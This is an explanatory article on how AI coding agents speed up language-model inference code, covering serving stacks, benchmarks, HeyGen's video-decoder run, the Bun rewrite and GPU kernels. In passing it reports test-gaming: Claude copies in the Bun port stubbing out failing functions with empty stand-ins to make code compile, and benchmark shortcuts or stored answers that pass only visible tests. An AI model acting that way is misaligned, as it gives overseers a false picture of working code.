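# How far AI coding agents can optimise the code that runs them

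## The code that runs a language model

Inference code is the software that uses a trained language model to answer a user's prompt. Training produces the model's weights, a large file of numbers. Inference code loads these weights onto graphics processors (GPUs), uses them to compute a response to the prompt, and sends back the text. Faster inference code lets the same hardware serve more people or return answers sooner.

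Coding agents can now help speed up the software that runs language models. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs programs and reads the results in a loop. In July, OpenAI reported in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten the company's production kernels, the small GPU programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. By OpenAI's own figures, this and other kernel improvements cut serving costs by 20%. Judging such a claim requires knowing what the software does, and the easiest way to learn that is to follow a single request through it.

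### From prompt to answer

A large service runs many copies of a language model, each on one or more GPUs, and a router chooses which copy handles each request. According to *Simple is Better* (2026), a study of request scheduling, all existing routing policies score the copies and send the request to the best one, though they may first drop unsuitable copies. The score can be simple. vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, multiplies the number of each copy's waiting requests by four, adds the number already running and picks the copy with the lowest total, as Gordic shows in *Inside vLLM*, a walkthrough of its code as of August 2025.

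A poor choice of copy leaves one GPU with a queue while another sits idle. It can also mean repeating work, because the copy that handled the earlier turns of a conversation may still hold intermediate results from them. *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* (Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov) describes how Cloudflare, a network company that hosts open models, persuaded its heaviest internal users to label requests from the same session, so that they would go to the copy holding the earlier results. The share of input tokens already in the cache at peak times rose from 60% to 80%.

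The request then goes to the inference engine on the chosen machine, which is the program that loads the model, groups requests and manages memory. vLLM and SGLang are two such engines. The engine and the routing above it make up the serving stack. The engine splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This is routine work for the machine's main processor (the CPU), but it is expensive to leave a GPU idle while it waits for the result. vLLM therefore does this work in a separate process, as Yucesoy and Li explain in *Life of an inference request (vLLM V1)* (2025).

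The request then joins a queue. Before each run of the model, a scheduler chooses which requests to include and how many tokens to process from each. Yucesoy and Li give an example with three prompts of 3, 5 and 12 tokens and a budget of 10 tokens per run. The first run processes both short prompts in full and two tokens of the long one. In the second run, the two short requests are already producing output and use one token each, which leaves room for eight more tokens of the long prompt. Its last two tokens are left for a later run. Engineers call this continuous batching. Without a limit on tokens per run, the forty-page contract could fill a run by itself and hold up everyone else's answers.

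Each run is a forward pass, in which tokens go through the model's layers in order and the model outputs probabilities for the next token. Prefill is the phase that processes the whole prompt. In every layer the model computes, for each token, a key and a value that later tokens will need, and the engine stores these in GPU memory as the KV cache. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the contract for every word of the summary. The available memory limits how much the engine can cache. vLLM allocates the cache in blocks of 16 tokens, and when the blocks run out it may evict a low-priority request and recompute that request's cache later.

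Prefill ends with the first token of the summary. Decode then generates the remaining tokens one after another, normally with a full pass through all the layers for each. A single pass involves many kernels. *SEIS* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which agents rebuilt a small inference engine called mini-sglang, counted 403 kernel calls per output token before the agents began. The model was Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters. Starting each kernel takes time, which engines reduce by recording the whole sequence once and replaying it (NVIDIA calls such a recording a CUDA graph). Some overhead remains. *TaxBreak* (2026), a study of this overhead, points out that serving techniques typically sit on top of general frameworks such as PyTorch, whose own execution adds to the user's wait.

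GPUs running a large model also wait for one another. The weights of Kimi K2.5, one of the models Cloudflare serves, take up about 560 GB, and an H100 GPU has about 80 GB of memory, so the engine has to split every pass across several GPUs, which exchange partial results.

At the end of the pass, the engine picks a token from the probabilities, turns it into text and streams it to the user. These steps can slow generation if the next pass has to wait for the CPU to handle the chosen token. In the best engine from SEIS, the agents moved the choice of token into the recorded GPU sequence.

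Agents have so far worked on some of these layers much more than others. In their survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, Shen, Huang and Dong (2026) find that research concentrates on building artefacts such as kernels, that work on run-time decisions such as routing and caching is only emerging, and that most methods stay within one stage. Staying within one stage is a limitation because the layers interact. Xu and colleagues note that faster kernels for one part of the model change the share of the run time that attention and scheduling take, so an engineer or agent has to revisit decisions that were right when they were made.

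### Why prefill and decode are slow for different reasons

A GPU stores the model's weights in memory and does arithmetic in separate compute units. It has to move each weight from memory to the compute units before using it, and the rate at which it can do this is the memory bandwidth. The two phases differ in how much computation the GPU does each time it moves a weight.

In prefill, the whole prompt is known in advance, so the engine can process its tokens together. If it processes 8,000 tokens at once, each weight it reads from memory is used for all 8,000, which takes so much arithmetic per byte that the compute units become the bottleneck. In decode, the model must produce each token before it can start on the next, so each weight read from memory is used for only one token per request. With a single user, the GPU reads the entire model from memory for every token it produces.

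According to *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, takes about 7 milliseconds to read the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters. A single user therefore cannot get more than one token every 7 milliseconds or so, however fast the GPU does the arithmetic. Every decode step also has to load the active KV cache, as *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) notes. Several requests can share one read of the weights, but each conversation mostly needs its own cache.

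An optimisation can therefore speed up one phase a lot and barely affect the other. Faster multiplication helps prefill, while decode gains more from moving fewer bytes or producing more tokens per forward pass. Quantisation, for example, reduces the bytes moved by storing numbers with fewer bits. Speculative decoding increases the tokens per pass by using a faster method to propose several tokens, which the main model then checks in one forward pass.

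These tendencies have exceptions. A large enough batch makes decode compute-bound too. With small batches, *Libtt* (2026), a compiler and runtime for Tenstorrent processors, lists program launches alongside weight reads as the operations that take most of the time in decode. A very small model has few weights to read, so launches can take up a larger share of its time. Researchers often experiment on small models, and some of the gains agents make there may shrink on a large one.

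Many operators now run the two phases on separate servers and tune each for its own bottleneck. After Cloudflare made this change, its 90th-percentile time per token (nine requests in ten were faster) fell from about 100 milliseconds to between 20 and 30. Cloudflare also retuned its configuration for new traffic around then, so the separation may not account for the whole improvement.

### One user's wait and everyone's throughput

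Engineers measure speed in at least three ways. Time to first token (TTFT) runs from the moment the user submits the request until the first token arrives, and so includes queueing and prefill. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average gap between tokens after that. *InferenceBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents set up and speed up a model server, computes it as

$$\text{TPOT} = \frac{t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{first}}}{n-1},$$

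where *n* is the number of generated tokens; the first token drops out because TTFT already covers it. Throughput is the number of tokens, or of finished requests, that the system produces per second for all users together.

Larger batches increase throughput but make each user wait longer. In a hypothetical model, reading the weights from memory takes 10 milliseconds, and each request in the batch adds 0.25 milliseconds for its own KV cache and arithmetic.

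| Requests in the batch | Time per pass (TPOT) | Tokens per second, all users | Time to write 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.25 ms | 98 | 5.1 s |
| 8 | 12 ms | 667 | 6 s |
| 32 | 18 ms | 1,778 | 9 s |
| 64 | 26 ms | 2,462 | 13 s |

Increasing the batch from one request to eight produces almost seven times the output and adds less than a second to the wait. Going from 32 to 64 produces 38% more output but makes everyone wait 44% longer. Each request adds a quarter of a millisecond to every decoding step, so no batch on this machine can exceed 4,000 tokens per second. The table also makes large batches look better than they are, because it leaves out new requests whose prompts need prefill while the others are decoding.

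Agents that build servers face the same trade-off between total output and the speed each user gets. *ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored agents by the value of the tokens their servers delivered per dollar of GPU time, counting only tokens delivered within set limits on time to first token (TTFT) and time per output token (TPOT). Claude Sonnet 5.5, working on a server for a small Gemma model, found that 36 simultaneous sessions produced more output than 32 but broke the TPOT limit more often, and it submitted the version with 32. The trade-off may also affect what customers pay. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists a Fast mode that generates tokens 1.5 times as fast for 2.5 times the cost. Smaller batches could explain the higher price, but so could other factors.

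A claim that code runs "three times faster" means little without knowing which measure improved and under what load. In *InferenceBench*, vLLM with its default settings completes about 49 times as many requests per second as a plain PyTorch server when up to 64 requests run at once. With the same settings, it delivers the first token for a single long prompt only 1.25 times as fast as the PyTorch server.

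### Whose code the agent is editing

Reports of AI systems that speed up AI systems cover three different situations. In the most common one, an agent optimises another model's inference code. In SEIS (Self-Evolving Inference Systems), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the engine that serves Qwen3-0.6B, and Claude achieved the best result, 3.27 times the original throughput. This did not make Claude itself faster. "Self-Evolving" refers to the engine, and Xu and colleagues state that "the agent is fixed throughout the experiment".

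In self-optimisation under human direction, a model works on the code that serves it, while people set the goals and remain responsible for what goes into production. OpenAI reported an example in April 2026, when it wrote that GPT-5.5 "helped improve the infrastructure that serves it". In July it went further, writing that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten kernels "autonomously", but it still described the model as speeding up a team's loop of measuring, changing and verifying. Such gains feed back because the next round of work runs on cheaper or faster inference.

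In full self-optimisation, a model would find, write, check and deploy changes to its own inference code without anyone approving the steps in between, and the next round would run on the changed code. Neither the experiments nor OpenAI's accounts described so far amount to this.

Researchers mostly have agents optimise the code that runs some other model, partly because they lack access to the code that runs the agent's own. Outsiders reach Claude or GPT through a paid interface and cannot see or edit the kernels behind it. But access cannot be the whole explanation, because the weights of some capable models are public. A group with enough hardware could have Kimi K2.5 optimise its own serving code.

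The number of GPUs required makes it hard to run these experiments on a model as large as Kimi K2.5. The main SEIS experiments comprised 480 sessions of up to two hours each, or at most 960 hours on a single H100. Kimi K2.5 would need seven H100s for its weights alone, with no room left for a KV cache, and every trial of a new kernel would occupy all seven. Xu and colleagues also chose their setup because mini-sglang's code is small enough for an agent to explore freely, and because both the goal and the checks on progress can be expressed in code.

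A common target also makes the results comparable. *InferenceBench* gave 15 agent configurations the same model (Mistral-7B), the same GPU and byte-identical requests. If each agent had optimised its own engine, it would have been impossible to tell whether a better result came from better engineering or an easier starting point. Zhong and colleagues begin *ServerBench* by noting that agents now have the chance to design the systems "supporting their own operation", but they test the agents on Gemma and Qwen models.

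The engineering skills carry over at least in part, since an agent that can profile and rewrite Qwen's engine could presumably start to do the same with the engine that runs it. But these experiments cannot provide evidence about feedback, because the agent does not run on the engine it improves.

### Code, weights and scaffold

If an agent finishes a job in half the time it used to take, its inference code, its weights or its scaffold may have changed. With faster inference code, the same model produces essentially the same tokens sooner. A model with new weights is, strictly speaking, a different model, and it may need fewer tokens. OpenAI says that it trained GPT-5.6 to take a more direct path through a task, which saves tokens. The scaffold, such as Claude Code or Codex, is the program around the model that gives it tools and manages what it reads, and improving it can also make the agent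 faster.

Changes to the scaffold can reduce the computation needed for inference, even when the inference code stays the same. For example, OpenAI's scaffold adds new messages only at the end of the conversation, so the beginning of each request matches the previous one exactly and the engine can reuse its cache.

Two techniques are hard to classify as changes to either code or weights. Quantisation needs no further training, and the engines in SEIS apply it in their kernels, but it changes the numbers the model computes with and can change its answers. Speculative decoding often relies on a small draft model, which has its own weights. GPT-5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the design of its draft model and supervised the training, and OpenAI says this work improved token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. The work did not change the main model's weights, and the main model still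 accepts or rejects every proposed token. Even if this is counted as code optimisation, it required a training run and was as much machine learning research as programming.

An older line of work on self-improving programs tries instead to improve the improver, meaning whatever devises the changes. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) proposed a theoretical program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues had GPT-4 improve the scaffolding program that called it. They declined to call this full recursive self-improvement because the language model itself stayed the same. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) is a coding agent that modifies its own code and keeps an archive of the variants, but the procedure that selects which variants to build on remains fixed.

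## How a coding agent makes a program faster

An agent speeds up a program much as a human engineer does. It times the program, finds out where the time goes and makes a change that it guesses will help. Then it checks that the program still gives the right answers and times it again. It keeps the change if the program is still correct and runs faster. Otherwise, it restores the old version and tries something else. This routine isn't specific to inference code, so agents' results on image libraries and web servers are relevant to how they would do on an inference engine.

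### The optimisation loop

The loop starts when the agent times the program on a workload, a fixed input that represents how people really use it. Timings vary even when the code hasn't changed, because other programs compete for the processor and data may or may not already be in a cache. An agent that times a change only once can mistake chance for a speedup, so a careful agent repeats each measurement and ignores differences smaller than the usual variation.

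Agents do not always check that their changes make a program faster. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' performance fixes in real repositories, cites a count in which 45.7% of agents' proposed performance changes included a description of how the agent had validated them, compared with 63.6% of human ones. It also cites an experiment in which an agent's success rate on 81 performance bugs in .NET programs rose from 3% to 20% when it had to benchmark its own fixes.

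Next comes profiling. A profiler records how much of the running time each part of the program takes, and the agent needs to know this because speeding up a part that hardly matters achieves hardly anything. If a part takes up a share *p* of the running time and the agent makes it *s* times as fast, the whole program speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Making one function faster speeds up the whole program by a smaller factor, a limit known as Amdahl's law. If a function takes 20% of the running time and the agent makes it ten times as fast, the program speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.8 + 0.02), or about 1.22. Even an infinitely fast function would only give 1.25. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) reports a similar effect in practice. Agents rewrote functions in Lean versions of 17 programs. Lean is a language in which one can prove that two functions always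 return the same result. The rewritten functions also made the complete programs faster, but the gains were smaller than for the functions alone.

Once a profile has shown which code is slow, the agent still has to work out what to change. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this kind of work. One of its tasks is to speed up how Pillow, a Python image library, counts the frames in a TIFF file. Pillow loaded the frames one after another. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a version that goes from one frame's entry in the file to the next without decoding any images. According to the paper, the work now grows in proportion to the number of frames rather than its square, and the code runs about 4.2 times as fast on files with many frames.

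After the edit, the agent runs the program's tests or compares the new output with the old, because a speedup is of little use if the edit broke the program. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of twelve optimisation tasks, warns that large gains can still come from shortcuts that work only on the visible tests.

The instructions that agents receive on GSO, reproduced in Epoch AI's *GSO*, cover only part of this loop: exploring the code, writing a script that times an example, editing the source, rebuilding it and running the script again. They do not mention a profiler or what to do when a change doesn't help. The *PerfAgent* system (2026) adds a profiler and uses its results to guide each round of changes.

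### One session, single experiments or a population

In one long session, the agent makes all these decisions itself. It can see the whole history, so a failed attempt can inform the next one. It also decides when to stop, and agents have tended to stop early. In the 2025 runs on GSO, three-quarters of attempts ended before 100 steps, although the agents had a budget of at least 200. Shetty and colleagues also found that eight separate attempts of 50 steps each did better than one attempt of 400 steps. A long attempt can spend most of its steps on a poor idea, whereas separate attempts start from different ideas. The comparison counts a task as solved if any of the eight attempts succeeds, so using this approach in practice also requires a way to identify the successful attempt.

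Keep-or-revert loops replace some of the agent's judgement with a fixed rule. The best-known example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built to improve the training of a small language model. *Autoresearch*, a guide to its code, explains that in each cycle the agent edits the training script, saves the change and trains a model for about five minutes. If the model predicts unseen text better than before, the agent keeps the change and builds the next experiment on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%. Together, the 20 changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

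A loop that always returns to the best version so far can get stuck. Some improvements take two changes, the first of which makes the program slower, so the agent discards it before trying the second. Evolutionary search, which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses, reduces this risk by keeping many candidate programs at once. A selection procedure picks one of them, a language model proposes a variation, and an automatic test scores the result. A slower candidate can survive for a while if it seems worth building on. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* describes autoresearch as partly like evolutionary search, but with an "elitist" selection rule under which only the best version survives. Keeping a population usually takes many more test runs, which is practical when a test takes seconds but much less so when each test requires starting up a large model on several GPUs.

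Developers can also chain sessions, so that each new agent starts from the code the last one left. In a small pilot of this in *PERFOPT-Bench*, the extra rounds seemed to bring further gains, though the chained agents also had a larger total budget. In the paper's main experiment, none of seven combinations of model and agent framework was consistently the best. Changing the framework around the same model changed which tasks it did well on, even where the averages stayed close. Each combination had only one run per task, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

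### A video decoder from 14.47 to 4.79 seconds

HeyGen, a company that makes AI video, has published an unusually complete account of one such loop. *Auto-Optim* (Somov, 2026) describes how Claude Code sped up the decoder of the video model Wan 2.2 on a single H100 GPU. The decoder is the model's last stage and turns its internal representation into video frames. Claude Code was therefore optimising inference code, but for a different model from the one it runs on. All the figures are HeyGen's own.

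The agent could edit only one file and could not change the script that compared each new version's video with the original's. A separate program ran the loop, decided whether to keep each change, logged every attempt, and ran a profiler after each success.

| Version | Time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with 32-bit numbers | 14.47 s | 1.00× |
| 16-bit numbers | 8.42 s | 1.72× |
| CUDA graph and a change to the convolutions | 7.42 s | 1.95× |
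| PyTorch's compiler | 6.64 s | 2.18× |
| Rewritten caching | 4.82 s | 3.00× |
| Final refinements | 4.79 s | 3.02× |

Most of the early gain came from switching to 16-bit numbers, which the H100 can multiply in special fast units. PyTorch's compiler then helped a little by combining several operations into one kernel (fusing them), so that the GPU doesn't have to write every intermediate result to memory and read it back.

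The agent got stuck at 6.64 seconds. It switched compiler settings on and off for gains of a fraction of a percent, although its profiler had already shown why the compiler was improving the speed so little. The decoder processes the video piece by piece, and the bookkeeping between pieces, which ran on the CPU, broke the computation into fragments too small to be worth fusing.

HeyGen's engineers then added a rule that the agent should treat gains below 1% as noise. After two such gains in a row, it had to stop adjusting settings and make a structural change to whatever the profiler listed as taking the most time. A few experiments later, the agent rewrote the decoder's caching so the compiler could handle the whole block in one piece, and the time fell to 4.82 seconds.

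The article's title describes a run with "no human in the loop", which is hard to reconcile with the team's rule change. Somov calls that change the most important thing the team did during the run. The engineers had already reached the same threefold speedup in 105 experiments that they steered by hand, so they knew that 6.64 seconds could be improved. Someone without that knowledge might have accepted the plateau. The new rule is part of HeyGen's published instructions, so a later run could start with it, but one run is not enough to tell whether the agent would have reached the threefold speedup without it.

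The 3.02× speedup also depends on the starting point. According to Somov, most teams switch to 16-bit numbers, apply the compiler and stop. The agent had done that and a little more by the time it reached 6.64 seconds. The gain from that point is 1.39×.

The speedup seems to be real. A second agent, with no memory of the first one's work, measured 4.758 seconds and checked the code, finding no stored outputs or special treatment of the test video. Somov's claim that the agent "had hit the hardware floor" has less support. The GPU was busy 99.8% of the time, almost all of it in the convolution kernels, but a busy GPU can still be running an inefficient kernel. The winning version contains no hand-written kernels, so an agent that wrote its own convolutions might have made the program faster still.

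### Performance tasks from real repositories

HeyGen picked one program, and companies tend to publish their successes. Benchmarks give a fairer picture because every agent gets the same tasks. Each task in GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency starts from a human developer's change that made real software faster. The agent gets the code from before that change, and the benchmark compares the agent's patch with the developer's.

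Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, checked whether the experts' patches are a stable target. They ran all 740 patches three times on each of four types of cloud machine, and counted a patch as valid only if it met the benchmark's standard in every run.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the timing runs on | Newest published score | Expert patches that stayed valid |
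|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | Generated performance tests | 44.1% of tasks | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | The repositories' existing unit tests | None comparable | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | Workloads that people annotated by hand | 0.348 | 411 |

SWE-Perf is the weakest of the benchmarks. Its median expert patch changed the running time by only 0.03%, far less than the normal variation between runs. Chen and colleagues suspect that ordinary unit tests do not exercise the improved code hard enough. They also found no public agent outputs for SWE-Perf that they could compare, so the benchmark adds little to what is known about agents.

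The tasks in GSO come from ten codebases, and about 60% require changes outside Python. According to the GSO leaderboard, an agent solves a task if its code passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the expert's speedup. The leaderboard also lists a second score that penalises cheating, such as storing answers. In the first results, from 2025, every model solved fewer than 5% of the tasks on a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 was later the first to reach 25%, according to GSO. The newest results in Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* dataset are 44.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 42.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 40.2% for GPT-5.5. The best current agents would probably score higher, because the dataset has no entry for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that rebuilt an inference engine in SEIS.

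*SWE-fficiency* (2025) measures how close an agent's speedup comes to an expert's, instead of setting a threshold. Its tasks come from nine widely used libraries, mostly in Python and Cython. For each task, the speedup ratio is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's, so a ratio of 1 means that the agent matched the expert. Ma and Reddi (2026) report in *SWE-fficiency* that the best agents scored below 0.23 when the benchmark came out. The highest score published since then appears to be MiniMax M3's 0.348, listed on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results. MiniMax M3 was the only model in the site's SWE-fficiency table as of June 2026.

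It would be natural to conclude that agents achieve between a quarter and a third of an expert's speedup. The way the benchmark averages its results makes that conclusion wrong. With *N* tasks, the overall score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{N}{\sum_i 1/\max(\text{SR}_i,\ 0.001)},$$

where SR*ᵢ* is the speedup ratio on task *i*. This is a harmonic mean, in which very low values count heavily. Imagine an agent that equals the expert on 497 tasks and changes nothing on the last one, where the expert made the code 1,000 times as fast. That one task has a ratio of 0.001 and adds 1,000 to the sum, while the other 497 together add 497. The agent's score is 498/1,497, or 0.33.

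Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 had a median speedup ratio of 1.006 and beat the expert on 258 of the 498 tasks, yet its overall score was only 0.155. When they limited how much a single task could lower the score, it rose to 0.952 and the agent moved from third place to first. The low overall score reflects a few tasks on which the agent missed an enormous speedup or failed to produce working code. Those tasks may matter more than the median to someone who wants to let an agent change production code without review.

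Choosing the best patch from several agents narrows the gap with experts further. Chen and colleagues examined ten public submissions for each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose expert patches were still valid. At least one submission matched or beat the expert on 384 tasks, and at least one passed the tests and made the program faster on 449. On the 66 tasks where no submission matched the expert, the best patch typically reached 85% to 88% of the expert's speedup. No single agent did this well, but a team with a reliable test and timing script could run ten agents and keep the fastest correct patch.

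Agents seem to fall short for different reasons than they used to. On the first version of GSO, o4-mini did about five times as well on Python tasks as on tasks involving C or C++. When asked to speed up a NumPy function whose slow part was in C, it left the C code alone and wrote a Python replacement that covered only some cases. Ma and Reddi found that agents worked on the wrong file or function about 71% of the time and tended to stop once they had found a small gain, as Claude did at 6.64 seconds. In the newer submissions that Chen and colleagues examined, the best patch used the same general kind of optimisation as the expert's for 32 of the 66 remaining tasks, which suggests that the agent had a suitable idea but did not carry it far enough.

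These benchmarks make some parts of the job easier than they would be at a company. The agent gets a script that shows what is slow, whereas an engineer usually has to work that out from complaints or dashboards. The experts' patches are also public, so a model may have seen some of them in training.

### Translating a whole program

Benchmark tasks usually change one part of a library, but Jarred Sumner had agents rewrite an entire program. Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser, and its 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, were in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Forgetting to release it causes a leak, and releasing it twice can crash the program. Rust's compiler prevents many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated the code into Rust in 11 days in May, under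 Sumner's supervision. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so he is writing about his employer's model.

The aim was stability, and the port kept the existing design. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code and two others, which saw only the change, looked for reasons it was wrong. At one stage the translated program had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents worked through in parallel. Bun's tests, which contain more than a million checks, are written in TypeScript, so they worked for both versions. Sumner merged the port once all the tests passed on six platforms.

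Sumner had to step in several times. Early on, some copies of Claude ran version-control commands that disturbed the others' work. Later, when told to make the code compile, they replaced functions that failed to compile with empty stand-ins. Like HeyGen's engineers, Sumner responded by changing the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

The speedup was small. Sumner measured Bun's servers handling 2.8% to 4.8% more requests per second and software builds running 2.2% to 4.7% faster. He attributes this to Rust's ability to optimise across the boundary between Rust and C++ code. If he is right, the gain came more from the new language than from the agents' ideas.

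Memory use improved far more where the old version leaked. After 2,000 builds in one process, the Zig version used 6,745 MB and the Rust version 609 MB. The program file also shrank by about 20% on Linux and Windows, partly because of separate work by the team after the port. The new version fixes 128 bugs. Sumner counts 19 new bugs from the translation, which the team has since fixed. One arose because Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of check, while Rust removes both the check and that code from release builds. The Zig and Rust lines looked almost identical, and Bun's tests had not caught the difference.

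The work before the merge cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do it by hand, and says the team would never have done so. How much credit the translation deserves for the improvement also depends on how good the old code was. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) recalls that Sumner's fast pace in the early days led to mediocre engineering. Kelley created Zig, so he may have his own reasons to blame the code rather than the language.

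The new version is in wide use. Claude Code, which runs on Bun, switched to the Rust version in June, and its typical start-up time on Linux then fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds. Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program. A Claude model, under human direction, had rewritten software that its own scaffold runs on, though none of that software was inference code.

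### From 3× to 52× on one program

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same optimisation task, described in *When AI builds itself*. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

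Because the starting code stayed the same, the rise is good evidence that the models became much better at this kind of work within a year, if Anthropic's own measurements are accurate. The size of the speedup is harder to interpret because it also depends on how slow the starting code was. Code that can be made 52 times as fast must have been very far from optimal. Production inference code usually has less room for improvement because engineers have already tuned it. If a kernel already runs at half the speed the hardware allows, no agent can more than double its speed. The 20% cut in serving costs that OpenAI reported may therefore have been harder to achieve than a large speedup on untuned code.

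The human comparison is also limited because it gives only the time a researcher needs to reach a 4× speedup. Someone with a few weeks might get much further.

Anthropic also chose the program, the goal and the checks in advance. Engineers who maintain a serving stack have to decide which part to work on, which users' traffic to measure, and sometimes whether a slightly different output is acceptable. Results on a single program don't show how much an agent's performance varies between programs, as Claude Opus 4.6's did on SWE-fficiency.

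## Writing faster GPU kernels

A few kernels do most of a language model's arithmetic. According to NVIDIA, matrix multiplication accounts for about 70% of the arithmetic in inference and attention for another 25%. Their shares of the running time can differ, because decoding spends much of its time waiting for memory. Kernels also suit agents well because they are short programs with exact mathematical definitions, so an agent can quickly test and time a new version.

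### What a kernel author controls

A GPU's main memory holds tens of gigabytes of data, including the weights and the KV cache, but reading from it is slow. Each group of compute units also has a much faster on-chip memory, which holds only a few hundred kilobytes. A kernel copies data from main memory into on-chip memory, computes with it and writes the results back. The kernel's author decides what to copy, when and how often.

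Fusion reduces copying by combining several operations into one kernel. For example, a model may have to compute SiLU(*a* + *b*) × *c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are arrays of 100 million numbers and SiLU is a simple function applied to each number.

| Kernel | Arrays read | Arrays written |
|---|---|---|
| Add *a* and *b* | 2 | 1 |
| Compute SiLU | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply by *c* | 2 | 1 |
| Total for three separate kernels | 5 | 3 |
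| One fused kernel | 3 | 1 |

At 2 bytes per number, each array takes up 200 MB. The fused kernel keeps the sums and the SiLU values on the chip, so it moves 0.8 GB to and from main memory, compared with 1.6 GB for the separate kernels. On a GPU that moves 2 TB per second, this cuts the time from 0.8 to 0.4 milliseconds, although both versions do the same arithmetic.

FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, applies the same idea on a larger scale. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens, each head in the attention layer can produce up to 64 million scores that compare pairs of tokens. A simple implementation writes all the scores to main memory and reads them back. FlashAttention processes them in blocks and keeps only running totals.

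In matrix multiplication, the GPU needs each number many times. Every entry of the product combines a whole row of one matrix with a whole column of the other. A kernel that fetched the row and column again for each entry would read 2*n*³ numbers to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices. With tiling, it computes a block of *T* × *T* entries at once and uses each number it fetches *T* times, so that

$$\text{numbers read} = \frac{2n^3}{T}.$$

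For *n* = 4,096, tiles with *T* = 128 reduce the reads from 137 billion to about 1.1 billion. Larger tiles save more reads but need more on-chip memory, and they can leave too few tiles to keep every compute unit busy. The best size depends on the GPU and the shapes of the matrices.

In *AI as a Compiler*, Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rewrite kernels from Triton, a popular kernel language whose compiler handles many hardware details. For a matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers on an H100, Astra chose instructions that each cover a block four times as wide as Triton's. Its kernel also fetched the next tile while the GPU was working on the current one. It ran 1.61 times as fast as the Triton version.

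Smaller number formats reduce the time spent moving data and multiplying it on tensor cores, the GPU's fast matrix units. The largest speedup in the same experiment, 3.34×, came from a kernel for BitDelta, a method that stores the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original using one bit per weight. Astra's kernel unpacked the bits directly into the form that tensor cores need.

Kernel authors can also reduce launch overhead, the time the GPU loses between kernels. *CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a megakernel that runs an entire mixture-of-experts layer, in which each token goes through only a few of many sub-networks. Agents adapted it to NVIDIA's newer B200 GPU. The adapted version was 6.2 times as fast as one derived from NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM library when timed from the program's call to the result, but 1.2 times as fast on GPU execution time alone. Most of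 the 6.2× speedup came from fewer gaps between launches and simpler handling of temporary memory. An engine that already replays its launches as a CUDA graph would probably gain much less.

### From plain PyTorch to harder baselines

*KernelBench* (2025) made kernel writing a standard test for language models. Each of its 250 tasks gives a model some PyTorch code and asks for a faster version. The tasks range from single operations to complete model architectures. The main score is

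$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{kernel } i \text{ is correct and } s_i > p\right],$$

where *sᵢ* is the speedup over PyTorch on task *i*. In other words, fast₁ is the share of tasks on which the model's kernel is both correct and faster than PyTorch. In the first results, from February 2025, models that had one attempt per task achieved this on fewer than 20% of tasks on average.

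The significance of such a result depends on how PyTorch was running. In its default "eager" mode, PyTorch carries out operations one at a time without fusing them, so the fused kernel in the example above would be twice as fast. But PyTorch's own compiler, which users can turn on with a line of code, can make the same fusion, so an agent that beats eager mode may only have done what the compiler does automatically.

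Beating a tuned vendor library at a single large matrix multiplication is much harder than beating eager mode, because specialists have spent years optimising that operation. A 5% speedup over the library is more impressive than a doubling over eager mode. The gain may still hold for only one matrix size, since the library has to handle every size its users need.

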